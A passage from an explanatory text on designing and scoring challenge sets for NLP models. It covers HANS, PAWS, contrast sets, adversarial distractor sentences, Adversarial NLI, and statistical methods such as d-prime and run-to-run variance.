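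The conjunctions show why the matching entailed pairs are useful. BERT's 39% on conjunctions is its highest score in this group, but much of it probably comes from a general tendency not to answer "entailment" for sentences with "and". BERT also gave that answer unusually rarely when the conclusion did follow. Judged by the difference in the last column, BERT did better on prepositional phrases, though it still labeled three quarters of the invalid conclusions there as entailed.

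The overlap rule therefore describes BERT's behavior well on swaps and passives, but less well elsewhere. McCoy and colleagues take BERT's partial success in this group as a sign that it uses word order more than the other models do. They could not tell whether this came from BERT's design or from the much larger amount of text it was trained on.

The constituent group has similar exceptions. Given a premise like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT correctly answered "non-entailment" about half the time for "The doctor resigned" but never for "The lawyer danced". When the premise began with a word like "because", which does imply that the first event happened, BERT correctly answered "entailment" every time. It had evidently learned something about "if", but perhaps only that the clause right after it is doubtful, since a model that understood conditionals would have answered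 "non-entailment" for both clauses.

### A small test of who did what

An NLI item tests grammar indirectly, since the model has to work out who did what and then judge whether a second sentence follows. A simpler test is to give the model one sentence and ask who did the action. Psychologists have long used tests of this kind on people, and two of their findings suggest which rules to test for.

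In *The Nature of Cerebral Dominance in Speech Behaviour*, Bever describes experiments in which children used toy animals to act out sentences such as "The horse is kissed by the cow". Their understanding of these passives improved with age but got temporarily worse around age four, when more of them made the horse do the kissing. Bever proposed that listeners interpret any sequence of noun, verb and noun as actor, action and object, though he added that the children might simply be using the first-noun rule. Some children also reversed the roles in sentences like "It's the alligator that the horse kisses".

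Adults seem to follow a slightly different rule. MacWhinney, Bates and Kliegl (1984), in *Cue Validity and Sentence Interpretation in English, German, and Italian*, played people short sentences and asked which noun was the actor. When the verb stood between the two nouns, English speakers relied on word order and chose the first noun. When both nouns came before the verb, as in "the dog the cat chases", they chose the second. Both results fit a rule that the actor is the nearest noun before the verb.

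There is also some evidence that language models use positional rules. In *The Curious Case of Control*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) tested many models on sentences like "Ann promised Bob to leave", where Ann is to leave, and "Ann told Bob to leave", where Bob is. The largest group of models gave outputs that fit a positional rule that works for "promised" sentences but fails for "told" sentences. This surprised the researchers because the "told" type is far more common in such models' training text.

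Four sentence forms are enough to distinguish the first-noun rule from the nearest-noun rule. Two are clefts, which split a simple statement into two clauses to emphasize one part of it. In a subject cleft the emphasized noun is the agent, and in an object cleft it is the patient. *Learning from Impairment* (2024) reproduces a language-therapy protocol that uses the same four forms with reversible nouns. For each sentence below, the question is "Who did the calling?"

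| Form | Sentence | Correct answer | First-noun rule | Nearest noun before the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | "The pilot called the nurse" | pilot | pilot (right) | pilot (right) |
| Passive | "The pilot was called by the nurse" | nurse | pilot (wrong) | pilot (wrong) |
| Subject cleft | "It was the pilot that called the nurse" | pilot | pilot (right) | pilot (right) |
| Object cleft | "It was the pilot that the nurse called" | nurse | pilot (wrong) | nurse (right) |

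The two rules give the same answer on the first three forms and differ only on the object cleft. A test without object clefts therefore can't show which rule a model is using, no matter how many sentences it contains. With equal numbers of all four forms, the first-noun rule scores 50% and the nearest-noun rule 75%. The nearest-noun rule scores higher only because it gets object clefts right, and both rules get every passive wrong.

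Checking for "by" works as a shortcut here too. A model would get all four forms right if it picked the last noun when the sentence contains "by" and the nearest noun before the verb otherwise. It would fail on a fifth form, "The pilot near the nurse called the doctor", where the nearest noun before the verb is "nurse" but the pilot made the call. The object cleft is still needed, because a model that picks the first noun, or the last noun if there is a "by", gets the fifth form right and fails only on the object cleft. Each new pattern rules out some shortcuts, and the writer has to think of the shortcut before choosing the pattern.

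The program should also produce every sentence with the nouns in both orders, so that the pilot calls the nurse as often as the nurse calls the pilot. A model that always picks "pilot" over "nurse" will then score 50% on each form. Asking "Who was called?" as well helps distinguish a model that misreads the passive, which will get both questions wrong, from one that always names the first noun, which will get one right.

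### What templates cost

Templates make it easy to produce a large test. With twelve nouns and ten verbs, a program can write 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 sentences in each form, or 5,280 in the four forms above. But these test only four constructions, and after the first few hundred, more sentences of the same form add little. HANS likewise has 30,000 pairs but only thirty subcases. A mistake in a template also appears in every sentence made from it.

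The vocabulary is also narrow, and most of the sentences are short. This makes the cause of an error easier to find, but the results don't show how often a model would make the same error in a news report or a contract.

McCoy and Linzen's pilot shows why a wider vocabulary is hard to manage. They generated 200 pairs by recombining subjects, verbs and clauses from MNLI, using only combinations with some precedent in the data. Three workers checked each pair, and the researchers kept it only if two agreed that the example made sense and that the hypothesis did not follow. Only 88 pairs met this standard, including one with the premise "They claimed the cinema is in a steel sphere". At that rate, a set as large as HANS would require about 68,000 generated pairs and more than 200,000 human judgments.

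Even with a controlled vocabulary, some HANS sentences are strange. "The tourists by the actor called the authors" is grammatical, but few people would write it. "The senators paid in the office danced" is harder to read, because a reader first takes "paid" as something the senators did and then has to reread. BERT's low scores on such patterns may partly reflect how hard the sentences are. Difficulty can't explain its 0% on argument swaps, where both sentences are short and ordinary.

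Templates are also easy to memorize. Argument swaps are the only pattern in HANS in which the premise and the hypothesis have the same number of words. A model could get every swap right by answering "non-entailment" whenever the lengths match, without changing its answers on any other pattern. This rule would wrongly reject a hypothesis identical to its premise, but HANS contains no such pairs. A model is unlikely to learn the rule from MNLI but could easily learn it from examples built on the same templates, which matters when researchers use such examples to repair a model. The HANS pairs and the code that generates them have also been public since 2019, so newer models may have seen them in training. A high score from one of these models is more convincing if it also does well on new patterns.

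## Making test items from real sentences and from models' mistakes

Templates give the writer control over every word, but the sentences vary little and are easy to memorize. So researchers have also built tests from existing text by rearranging its words, changing its grammar, adding a misleading sentence or pairing each item with its opposite. Other researchers keep only the items that a simple rule or a trained model gets wrong. The language in these tests is more varied, but it is usually harder to tell why a model failed.

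### Swapping words in real sentences

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" use the same words but describe different journeys. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs built around this problem. The task is paraphrase identification, or deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. A common training set for it has about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 of those pairs have exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of these are paraphrases, so training on this set encourages a model to treat shared words as shared meaning.

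To make a new pair, a program takes a real sentence and tags each word with its part of speech, and each name as a person, place or organization. It then rearranges the words, moving each one only to a position with a matching tag. "New York" and "Florida" can trade places with each other, but not with "flights". A language model scores the results, and the program picks the most probable sentence that differs from the original. It keeps the pair only if the new sentence's log-probability is at most 3 below the original's, which makes the new sentence at least a twentieth as probable (assuming natural logarithms). Only about 3% of source sentences produced a usable swap.

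Annotators then corrected or rejected clumsy sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs on which at least four raters agreed. The raters were needed because about a third of the Quora swaps, and 12% of the Wikipedia swaps, still meant the same as the original. For example, swapping the centuries hardly changes a question about why the music of the 20th century is so different from that of the 21st. Most Wikipedia swaps did change the meaning, so the team added paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back.

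The table shows the accuracy of four models trained on the Quora pairs, first alone and then with 11,988 PAWS pairs added:

| Model | Ordinary Quora test | PAWS (Quora part), before | PAWS (Quora part), after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Decomposable Attention | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| ESIM | 85.3% | 38.9% | 66.5% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of the pairs in this part of PAWS are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%, close to BERT's score before the extra training. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, so the improvement in Decomposable Attention and ESIM may be little more than a change of default answer. BERT's score after it, 85%, is well above both baselines, and its score on the ordinary Quora test did not fall.

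PAWS measures sensitivity to word order in general. Some of its swaps exchange an agent and a patient, but others exchange adjectives ("Can a bad person become good?") or places, so the total score doesn't show which kind a model gets wrong. *ParaFusion* (2024), a later paraphrase dataset, calls a considerable portion of PAWS noisy. That may refer to an extra 656,000 Wikipedia pairs that Zhang and colleagues labeled without human judges, counting every swap as a non-paraphrase. If 12% of those swaps also kept their meaning, many of the labels are wrong.

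### Rewriting the grammar

A program can swap the arguments of a real sentence if it first works out who did what to whom. Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, used software that labels the agent and patient of each verb. They started with entailed hypotheses from SNLI, such as "A woman is using a large umbrella". The program turned this sentence into a passive with the same meaning, "A large umbrella is being used by a woman", and then into a reversed passive, "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", labelled *contradiction*. It skipped verbs like "meet" and "kiss" because the reversed sentence could still be true.

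The example shows the flaw in this method. Most real events are not reversible, so most of the reversed sentences are absurd. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, it got 96% of the reversed passives right.

They then tried a more plausible kind of reversal. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and many of its claims name two people. Reversing "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" gives a claim that sounds just as likely. The hypothesis-only classifier got only 16% of these person reversals right. The full models scored as follows, before and after training on examples of the same kind:

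| Model | Reversed passives, before | Reversed passives, after | Person reversals, before | Person reversals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 1% | 50% | 4% | 14% |
| ESIM | 1% | 98% | 3% | 62% |
| OpenAI's first GPT model | 5% | 99% | 0% | 75% |

The 98% and 99% scores are weak evidence that the models learned the passive, because they could have learned to reject absurd sentences instead. The person reversals are better evidence, but suitable sentences were so rare that the test set had only 69, and each one counts for 1.4 percentage points of the score.

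### Contrast sets

Another way to avoid absurd sentences is to have an expert do the editing. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that dataset creators make small changes to items from their own test set that alter the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Because the changes are small, most of the accidental cues in the original remain, and a model that relies on them will tend to repeat its old answer.

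One of their ten examples concerns parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A strong parser of the time attached the phrase correctly in 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited sentences, but got both right in only 17.3% of the pairs, so it got exactly one right in about 76%. One would expect this from a parser that usually attaches "with" to the same word whatever comes after it.

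The 17.3% is the parser's consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. Accuracy was 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited items than on the originals across all ten datasets. Gardner and colleagues also tested people on four of the datasets to check whether the edited items were simply harder. People's scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, less than the model's score on each of the four.

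Writing an edited item usually took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand, though the parsing items took about 15 minutes each. That is a modest amount of time, but the test covers only the changes the experts thought to make. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal a problem but can't confirm that a model has the skill. They also advise recording what each edit changes, because a total score alone gives little idea of which rule a model is following.

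### Adding a misleading sentence

In reading comprehension, a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. It can often do this by looking for a sentence that shares words with the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this shortcut by adding a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. They used SQuAD, a dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and built each sentence in four steps:

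1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It picks a false answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
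4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other workers remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.

This can give several usable sentences for one question. The main version of the test tries each one on the model and places the one that leads to the worst answer at the end of the paragraph.

SQuAD uses the F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave). If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model gives "Elway", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 67%.

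Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4% to 36.4% when the added sentence was the worst one for each model. With a randomly chosen sentence, the average was about 47%, so most of the fall did not depend on choosing the sentence to suit the model. People's scores fell from 92.6% to 79.5% with the worst-case sentence, but only to 89.2% with a random one. For the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence, which is strong evidence that the sentence caused them.

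The weakness of this method is that the added sentences are predictable. Jia and Liang retrained one model on examples with added sentences, and its test score rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the score fell to 39.2%. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers. *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020) uses a later version that inserts the sentence at a random position, which gives a model less to memorize.

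### Giving each item a mirrored twin

A test writer can sometimes cancel a cue by making it occur with the wrong answer as often as with the right one. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, did this for a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two statements connects them. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct statement is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

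BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. This was suspicious, since the task requires knowledge about the world that the items don't supply. Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a useful cue. It appeared in just one of the two statements in 64% of items, and that statement was correct 61% of the time. When they gave BERT only the two statements, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%.

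To remove such cues, they added a twin of every item, with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. When the claim is changed to "Google is a harmful monopoly", the right choice becomes the statement that all other search engines redirect to Google. A model that uses only the two statements chooses the same one both times, so it gets one item in each pair right and scores 50%. On the new test set, BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

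Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. Their result suggests that changing the claim had almost no useful effect on BERT's choices. But the training set had only 1,210 items, so the result is better evidence about what BERT learned from that dataset than about what it could have learned from a larger one.

Mirroring also cancels only the cues in the statements themselves. Niven and Kao mention that models trained on mirrored items scored above chance again by using combinations of words in the claim and the statement. As Schwartz and Stanovsky warned, balancing single words leaves combinations informative. Mirroring also needs a task in which every item has a natural opposite. Reversible sentences meet this condition, and writing each one with its nouns in both orders is a simple form of mirroring.

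### Dropping the questions that simple rules can answer

Instead of editing items, a researcher can collect many of them and discard those that are too easy. *Who did What* (Onishi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) used this method to build a reading test from news reports. Despite its name, the test has little to do with marking agents and patients. A program takes the first sentence of an article, replaces a person's name with a blank, and finds a second article about the same events. The model has to fill the blank with the name of someone mentioned in the second article. In one item, the choices are two Tottenham footballers, Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov, and the question describes the missing player as "the Bulgaria striker".

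News reports tend to introduce important people early and mention them often. Choosing the first person in the passage was therefore right 60% of the time, and choosing the most frequently mentioned person 61%, while random guessing would score 32%. If the first-person rule gets 60 of 100 questions right, removing 41 of those 60 lowers its score to 19 out of 59, or 32%. Onishi and colleagues did this for four rules at once, looking for the largest set of questions on which none of them did better than guessing. They had to remove 49.9% of the questions, and the four rules then scored 32 or 33%.

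Two people answered 84 of 100 sampled questions correctly, while the best model in 2016 scored 65%. But the filter worked only against the rules on its list, so a simple method that matched words and measured the distance between them still scored 51%.

Filtering is also a poor way to find out whether a model uses a particular shortcut. A model that always picked the first person would score 32% on this test and appear to be guessing. On a challenge set for that rule, it would score 0% on the items where the rule fails, which is much clearer evidence of the shortcut.

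### Writing items until a model fails

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people look for a model's weaknesses. A crowdworker received a passage and a label, such as *contradiction*, and wrote a hypothesis to match. The model then classified the pair. If it chose the intended label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Otherwise, other workers checked whether the intended label was correct.

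According to one passage, melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are for hand-to-hand combat. A worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the passage, but the model answered "entailment". The test items came only from confirmed errors like this one.

There were three rounds. Workers attacked BERT in the first, and groups of RoBERTa models in the second and third, each time after adding the examples from the previous round to the training data. About 18% of the hypotheses in the first round were confirmed errors, and 8 to 9% in the later ones. The table gives some of the resulting scores, where guessing would get 33%:

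| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, on SNLI and MNLI (attacked in round 1) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa, on SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa, with all three rounds added | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
| XLNet, with all three rounds added | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |

BERT scores 0% here because of how Nie and colleagues chose the items, and it would do so whatever the reasons for its errors. Its 0% on argument swaps in HANS means something different, because those items test a prediction about how BERT decides.

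Those reasons varied widely. In a sample of 500 items per round, 58% required outside facts or additional reasoning and 27% involved numbers. Changes in sentence structure were only one part of a "tricky" group that made up 23%. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, later classified all the items in the three development sets by type of inference, so researchers could score models on each type separately.

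### Whether selecting by failure is fair

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that a set of items on which current models fail is not necessarily a good test. Their first objection is that such a test rewards a model for making different errors from those models, rather than fewer. Suppose two models each get 10% of all possible items wrong, and a test consists only of the first model's errors. The first model scores 0%. The second scores 0% if it makes the same errors and 100% if it makes none of them, though the two models are equally accurate overall.

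They also object that the selection can remove items that test skills the task requires. If the attacked model handles passives well, few passives will end up in the test, and the test may miss a later model's failures on them.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the first effect with 18 models. Its automatic filter trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and discards the test items that most of the classifiers get right. Most of the models scored 80 to 90% on MNLI's ordinary development data. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%.

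The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Every model except the weakest fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model it was built on. Human annotators had also agreed less on the items that remained after filtering, so some of the extra difficulty probably came from ambiguous or mislabeled examples.

The scores on Adversarial NLI show a similar pattern. RoBERTa beat XLNet on MNLI and in round 1, but XLNet was ahead in the two rounds where the workers had attacked RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues are more cautious about this kind of test because they could examine only two attacked models, BERT and RoBERTa.

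Nie and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. In the later rounds, workers tried to fool a group of RoBERTa models, with one chosen at random for each attempt, so that they couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. Nie and colleagues suggest using a more varied group in future, and collecting a new round if models master the existing ones. Phang and colleagues agree that a mixed group might help, but expect it to cost more and not to solve the problem of ambiguous items. They also partly defend the unstable rankings. When most models score close to chance, a few items can change their order, so some instability is expected from any very hard test.

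Jia and Liang's results suggest that some kinds of test item depend more than others on the model they were made for. In another version of their test, a program searched for any ten words that would confuse a specific model, even if they were ungrammatical or meaningless. Strings chosen to confuse one model reduced its F1 score to 2.7%, but two models with a different design still scored about 50% on them. Grammatical sentences chosen for the same model reduced its score to 34.2%, and the other two models' scores to 32.7% and 34.2%. The meaningful sentences seem to exploit a weakness that the models share, while the word strings mostly exploit weaknesses specific to one model.

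Such items have had mixed results as training data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions either to fool a model or with no model involved. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a varied set of other tests. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) examined the effect of many rounds of collection, and Phang and colleagues cite it as evidence that the results improve.

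The objections matter most when a test is meant to rank models, and less when it is meant to find weaknesses. In the second case, someone still has to test the suspected cause of a weakness on new items.

### Having a language model write the items

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues advised against automating contrast sets, because automatically making an edit that changes the correct answer usually requires a model that can already do the task. Newer models make automation more practical. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite SNLI hypotheses with as few changes as possible. Gemini rewrote 500 examples of each of the three labels, once for each of the other two labels, which gave 3,000 items.

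They checked 10% of the items (300) by hand and considered the quality consistently high. If the sample was evenly split, it had only about 50 items for each of the six label changes, so they could have missed errors limited to one kind of change. The items may also contain giveaway phrases like those Proebsting and Poliak found. A hypothesis-only classifier could detect them.

Mixing human and model authors can also let models score unusually well from the answer choices alone. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of HellaSwag, a test in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. The paper recommends producing all the choices in the same way.

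Two systems from June 2026 also automate the search for failures. In *AdversaBench* (2026), a model repeatedly alters one of 45 hand-written prompts, for up to five rounds, until a panel of judges confirms that the tested model has made an error. The researchers set a reference answer for each prompt beforehand, so the verdict doesn't rest only on the judges' opinion. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) describes agents that write a whole test, check whether the items a model got wrong are valid, and compare those errors with its correct answers to similar items. The agents then write new items and test the same model again. The comparison could help identify a cause, but scores from the later rounds are open to Bowman and Dahl's objection because the items depend on one model's mistakes.

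An automatic quality check cannot replace a known correct answer. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), a language model wrote 43,227 school test questions, and 97.8% passed the system's own evaluator, but independent judges agreed only weakly with that evaluator about which questions to accept. For argument swaps, a template can determine the correct label, so a language model is more useful for varying the sentences around the swap.

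### Choosing a method

| Purpose | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a model follows one particular rule | Templates, or grammar edits restricted to reversible sentences | Narrow language, or too few suitable sentences |
| Measure sensitivity to word order in natural text | Word swaps with human labels, as in PAWS | One score for many kinds of swap |
| Check whether a good score on an existing test is deserved | Contrast sets or mirrored twins | Shortcuts that the edits leave intact |
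| Find out whether a model looks for matching words instead of an answer | Added sentences, as in Jia and Liang | A fixed position or style that a model can learn |
| Make a large test less vulnerable to known shortcuts | Filtering, as in *Who did What* | Other shortcuts that still work |
| Discover weaknesses nobody has thought of | People or models writing items until a model fails | Scores that depend on the model attacked |

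Researchers can also combine these methods. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning entry in a contest to write questions that a reading-comprehension model would get wrong. The team planned its questions around linguistic features instead of relying on trial and error, and the model failed on 62% of them. Each such question starts from a guess about what the model will get wrong, so researchers can test the same guess on other models.

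A test made by any method also needs items on which the shortcut gives the right answer. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) collected 620 real video clips, many of them sarcastic, in which the words suggest the opposite of what the speaker feels. Without special training, current models that take video, sound and text scored far below chance on these clips. But reversing every answer from a text-only model scored 94.4%, with no understanding of tone or expression. The researchers therefore report these results alongside results on 280 clips in which a facial expression or gesture is misleading instead of the words.

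## Scoring the test and ruling out other explanations

Very different models can get the same overall accuracy on a challenge set. Half the pairs in HANS are entailments, which means that a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, the same as flipping a coin. The table shows what four imaginary models would score on a test with this balance:

| Imaginary model | Entailed items | Non-entailed items | Overall | Pairs with both items right |
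|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "entailment" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Handles half the constructions and applies the overlap rule to the rest | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Handles every construction but slips at random on one item in four | 75% | 75% | 75% | 56% |

Separate scores for each label are enough to tell these models apart. They don't show which constructions the third model gets wrong, so a researcher also needs a score for each subcase.

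### Scoring items in pairs

The last column of the table counts a matched pair as correct only when a model gets both members right. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. The two premises contain the same words and the hypothesis is the same, so a model that ignores word order, or looks only at the hypothesis, gives the same answer twice. Its ordinary accuracy is 50%, but its pair score is 0%. The consistency score for contrast sets works the same way.

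If the items aren't in matched pairs, the two separate scores still limit the possible pair score. On HANS's conjunctions in 2019, BERT got 77% of one kind of item right and 39% of the other, so it could have gotten both right in at most 39% of pairs and at least 16% (77 + 39 − 100). On the passives, it scored 100% and 0%, so its pair score could only be zero.

Argument swaps have no entailed partner in HANS, but a test writer can add one with a passive paraphrase. "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer was visited by the doctor" but not "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that rejects both hypotheses would get full marks on the swap alone but no credit for the pair if both answers must be right.

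### Separating sensitivity from bias

On the conjunctions, BERT answered "entailment" for 77% of the pairs where that was correct and 61% of the pairs where it was not. Both figures depend on how well BERT could tell the two kinds of pairs apart (its sensitivity) and how readily it answered "entailment" in general (its bias). Psychologists separate sensitivity from bias with signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze yes-or-no judgments.

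The theory assumes that each item produces some amount of evidence for "entailment", and that the model gives this answer whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence varies from item to item and follows a bell curve for each kind of item. The two curves have the same spread, but the curve for true entailments is centered higher if the model has any sensitivity. A lower threshold makes the model say "entailment" more often for both kinds of item without changing the distance between the curves. That distance, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

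d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true entailments that the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-entailments that it wrongly accepts. Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so it is not the z used earlier to measure how unusual a correlation is. For example, z(0.50) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1 because 84% of the curve lies below one standard deviation above the mean. For the conjunctions,

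d′ = z(0.77) − z(0.61) = 0.74 − 0.28 = 0.46.

A model that can't tell the two kinds apart has a d′ of 0. With the threshold halfway between the curves, a d′ of 0.46 would give about 59% accuracy on each label, so BERT's sensitivity was weak. It was probably not zero, though, because with 1,000 items of each kind, the standard error of the 16-point difference is about 2 points.

The usual measure of bias is the criterion, c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. It is zero for an unbiased model and negative for one biased toward answering "entailment". BERT's criterion on the conjunctions is −0.51.

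Using d′ can change how the subcases compare. On relative clauses, BERT's hit rate was 99% and its false-alarm rate was 82%. The 17-point difference is almost the same as for conjunctions, but d′ is 2.33 − 0.92 = 1.41, about three times the d′ for conjunctions. This happens because, close to 100%, a small gap in percentage points corresponds to a large gap on the bell curve.

This also makes d′ unreliable at the extremes. On prepositional phrases, BERT's published hit rate is 100%, and z(1) is infinite. A common fix is to count half an error instead of none, which for 1,000 items gives a d′ of about 2.6. If BERT's actual hit rate was 99.5%, d′ would be 1.9. A researcher should therefore report the hit and false-alarm rates as well as d′.

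A model's bias toward answering "entailment" on HANS may be the shortcut itself. Every HANS pair has full word overlap, so a model that follows the overlap rule shows the same strong bias as one that answers "entailment" to everything. BERT's 84% accuracy on MNLI rules out the possibility that it always gives that answer.

### How much one training run can show

The 0% on argument swaps came from a single fine-tuned BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested how much such a result depends on chance by fine-tuning the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small output layer that produces the labels.

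On MNLI's development set, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On argument swaps, however, the scores ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The other non-entailed constructions in the lexical overlap group also varied widely, except for passives:

| Construction | First BERT (2019) | Lowest of 100 runs | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
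|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument swap | 0% | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase | 25% | 4% | 41% | 76% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | 18% | 9% | 33% | 67% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | 39% | 12% | 45% | 72% | 15 points |
| Passive | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1 point |

The first BERT was below average on all five constructions, so its 0% on argument swaps, though accurate for that model, understates how well BERT does in general. Its failure on passives is much more typical, since no run got more than 4% of them right. The better scores on swaps don't seem to come from a general bias against answering "entailment", because every run got at least 93% of the entailed pairs in this group right.

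A larger test set would not solve this problem. With 1,000 argument swaps, the standard error from the choice of items is about 1 point for a model that scores 19%, while the standard deviation between runs is 17 points. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, two runs of the same procedure would differ by about 19 points on average. Someone who trains one ordinary BERT and one modified BERT could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement.

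Comparisons are more reliable with several runs of each version. The standard error of a mean over n runs is the standard deviation divided by √n, or about 8 points for five runs and 3 points for twenty-five. With five runs of each version, a difference on argument swaps would have to exceed roughly 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A report should give the number of runs and the spread of their scores as well as the mean. A score from a single run is weak evidence about the architecture or training method, but it can still be useful to people who plan to use that exact trained model.

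Choosing the run with the best ordinary score doesn't help much. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. The top 15% of runs on the validation set beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 percentage points, so most of their advantage was luck with the particular validation examples. With the larger BERT, however, some runs really were much worse than others.

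Jordan also trained 1,000 image classifiers and estimated how much they differed after removing this kind of luck. On three test sets that differed from the training data, the estimated variance between classifiers was at least six times as large as on a new test set meant to match the original one. Challenge sets differ from the training data by design, so large differences between runs are not surprising. McCoy, Min and Linzen suspect that many different solutions fit MNLI about equally well, so that chance largely determines which one a model learns.

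### What people score on HANS

A low score would mean less if people also failed the test. McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to 200 crowdworkers, each of whom judged 57 pairs and 10 easy control items. In five of the controls the two sentences were identical, and in the other five the hypothesis negated the premise, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The doctor did not see the lawyer". The researchers excluded the 105 people who got any control wrong. Those people had spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each item, compared with 8.9 seconds for the 95 who remained.

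The remaining crowdworkers averaged 76%, well below the 92% that an earlier study reported for the same population on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%.

The pattern of errors is more informative than average accuracy. The crowdworkers got 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs right, while BERT got about 98% and 12%. These rates give the crowdworkers a d′ of about 1.4 and almost no bias (c = 0.03). BERT has a d′ of about 0.9 and a very strong bias toward "entailment" (c = −1.6). The comparison is rough, because the figures combine many constructions and the human sample gave some of them more weight than HANS does.

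Excluding half the participants could have inflated human accuracy, but it probably didn't create the balance between the labels. The overlap rule gives the right answer when the sentences are identical, and it gives no reason to accept a hypothesis that adds "did not", so a crowdworker who relied on it could have passed all ten controls and stayed in the sample. If many had done so, the non-entailed score would have been much lower than the entailed one. Similar average scores for the two labels could still hide differences between them on particular constructions.

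### How people misread such sentences

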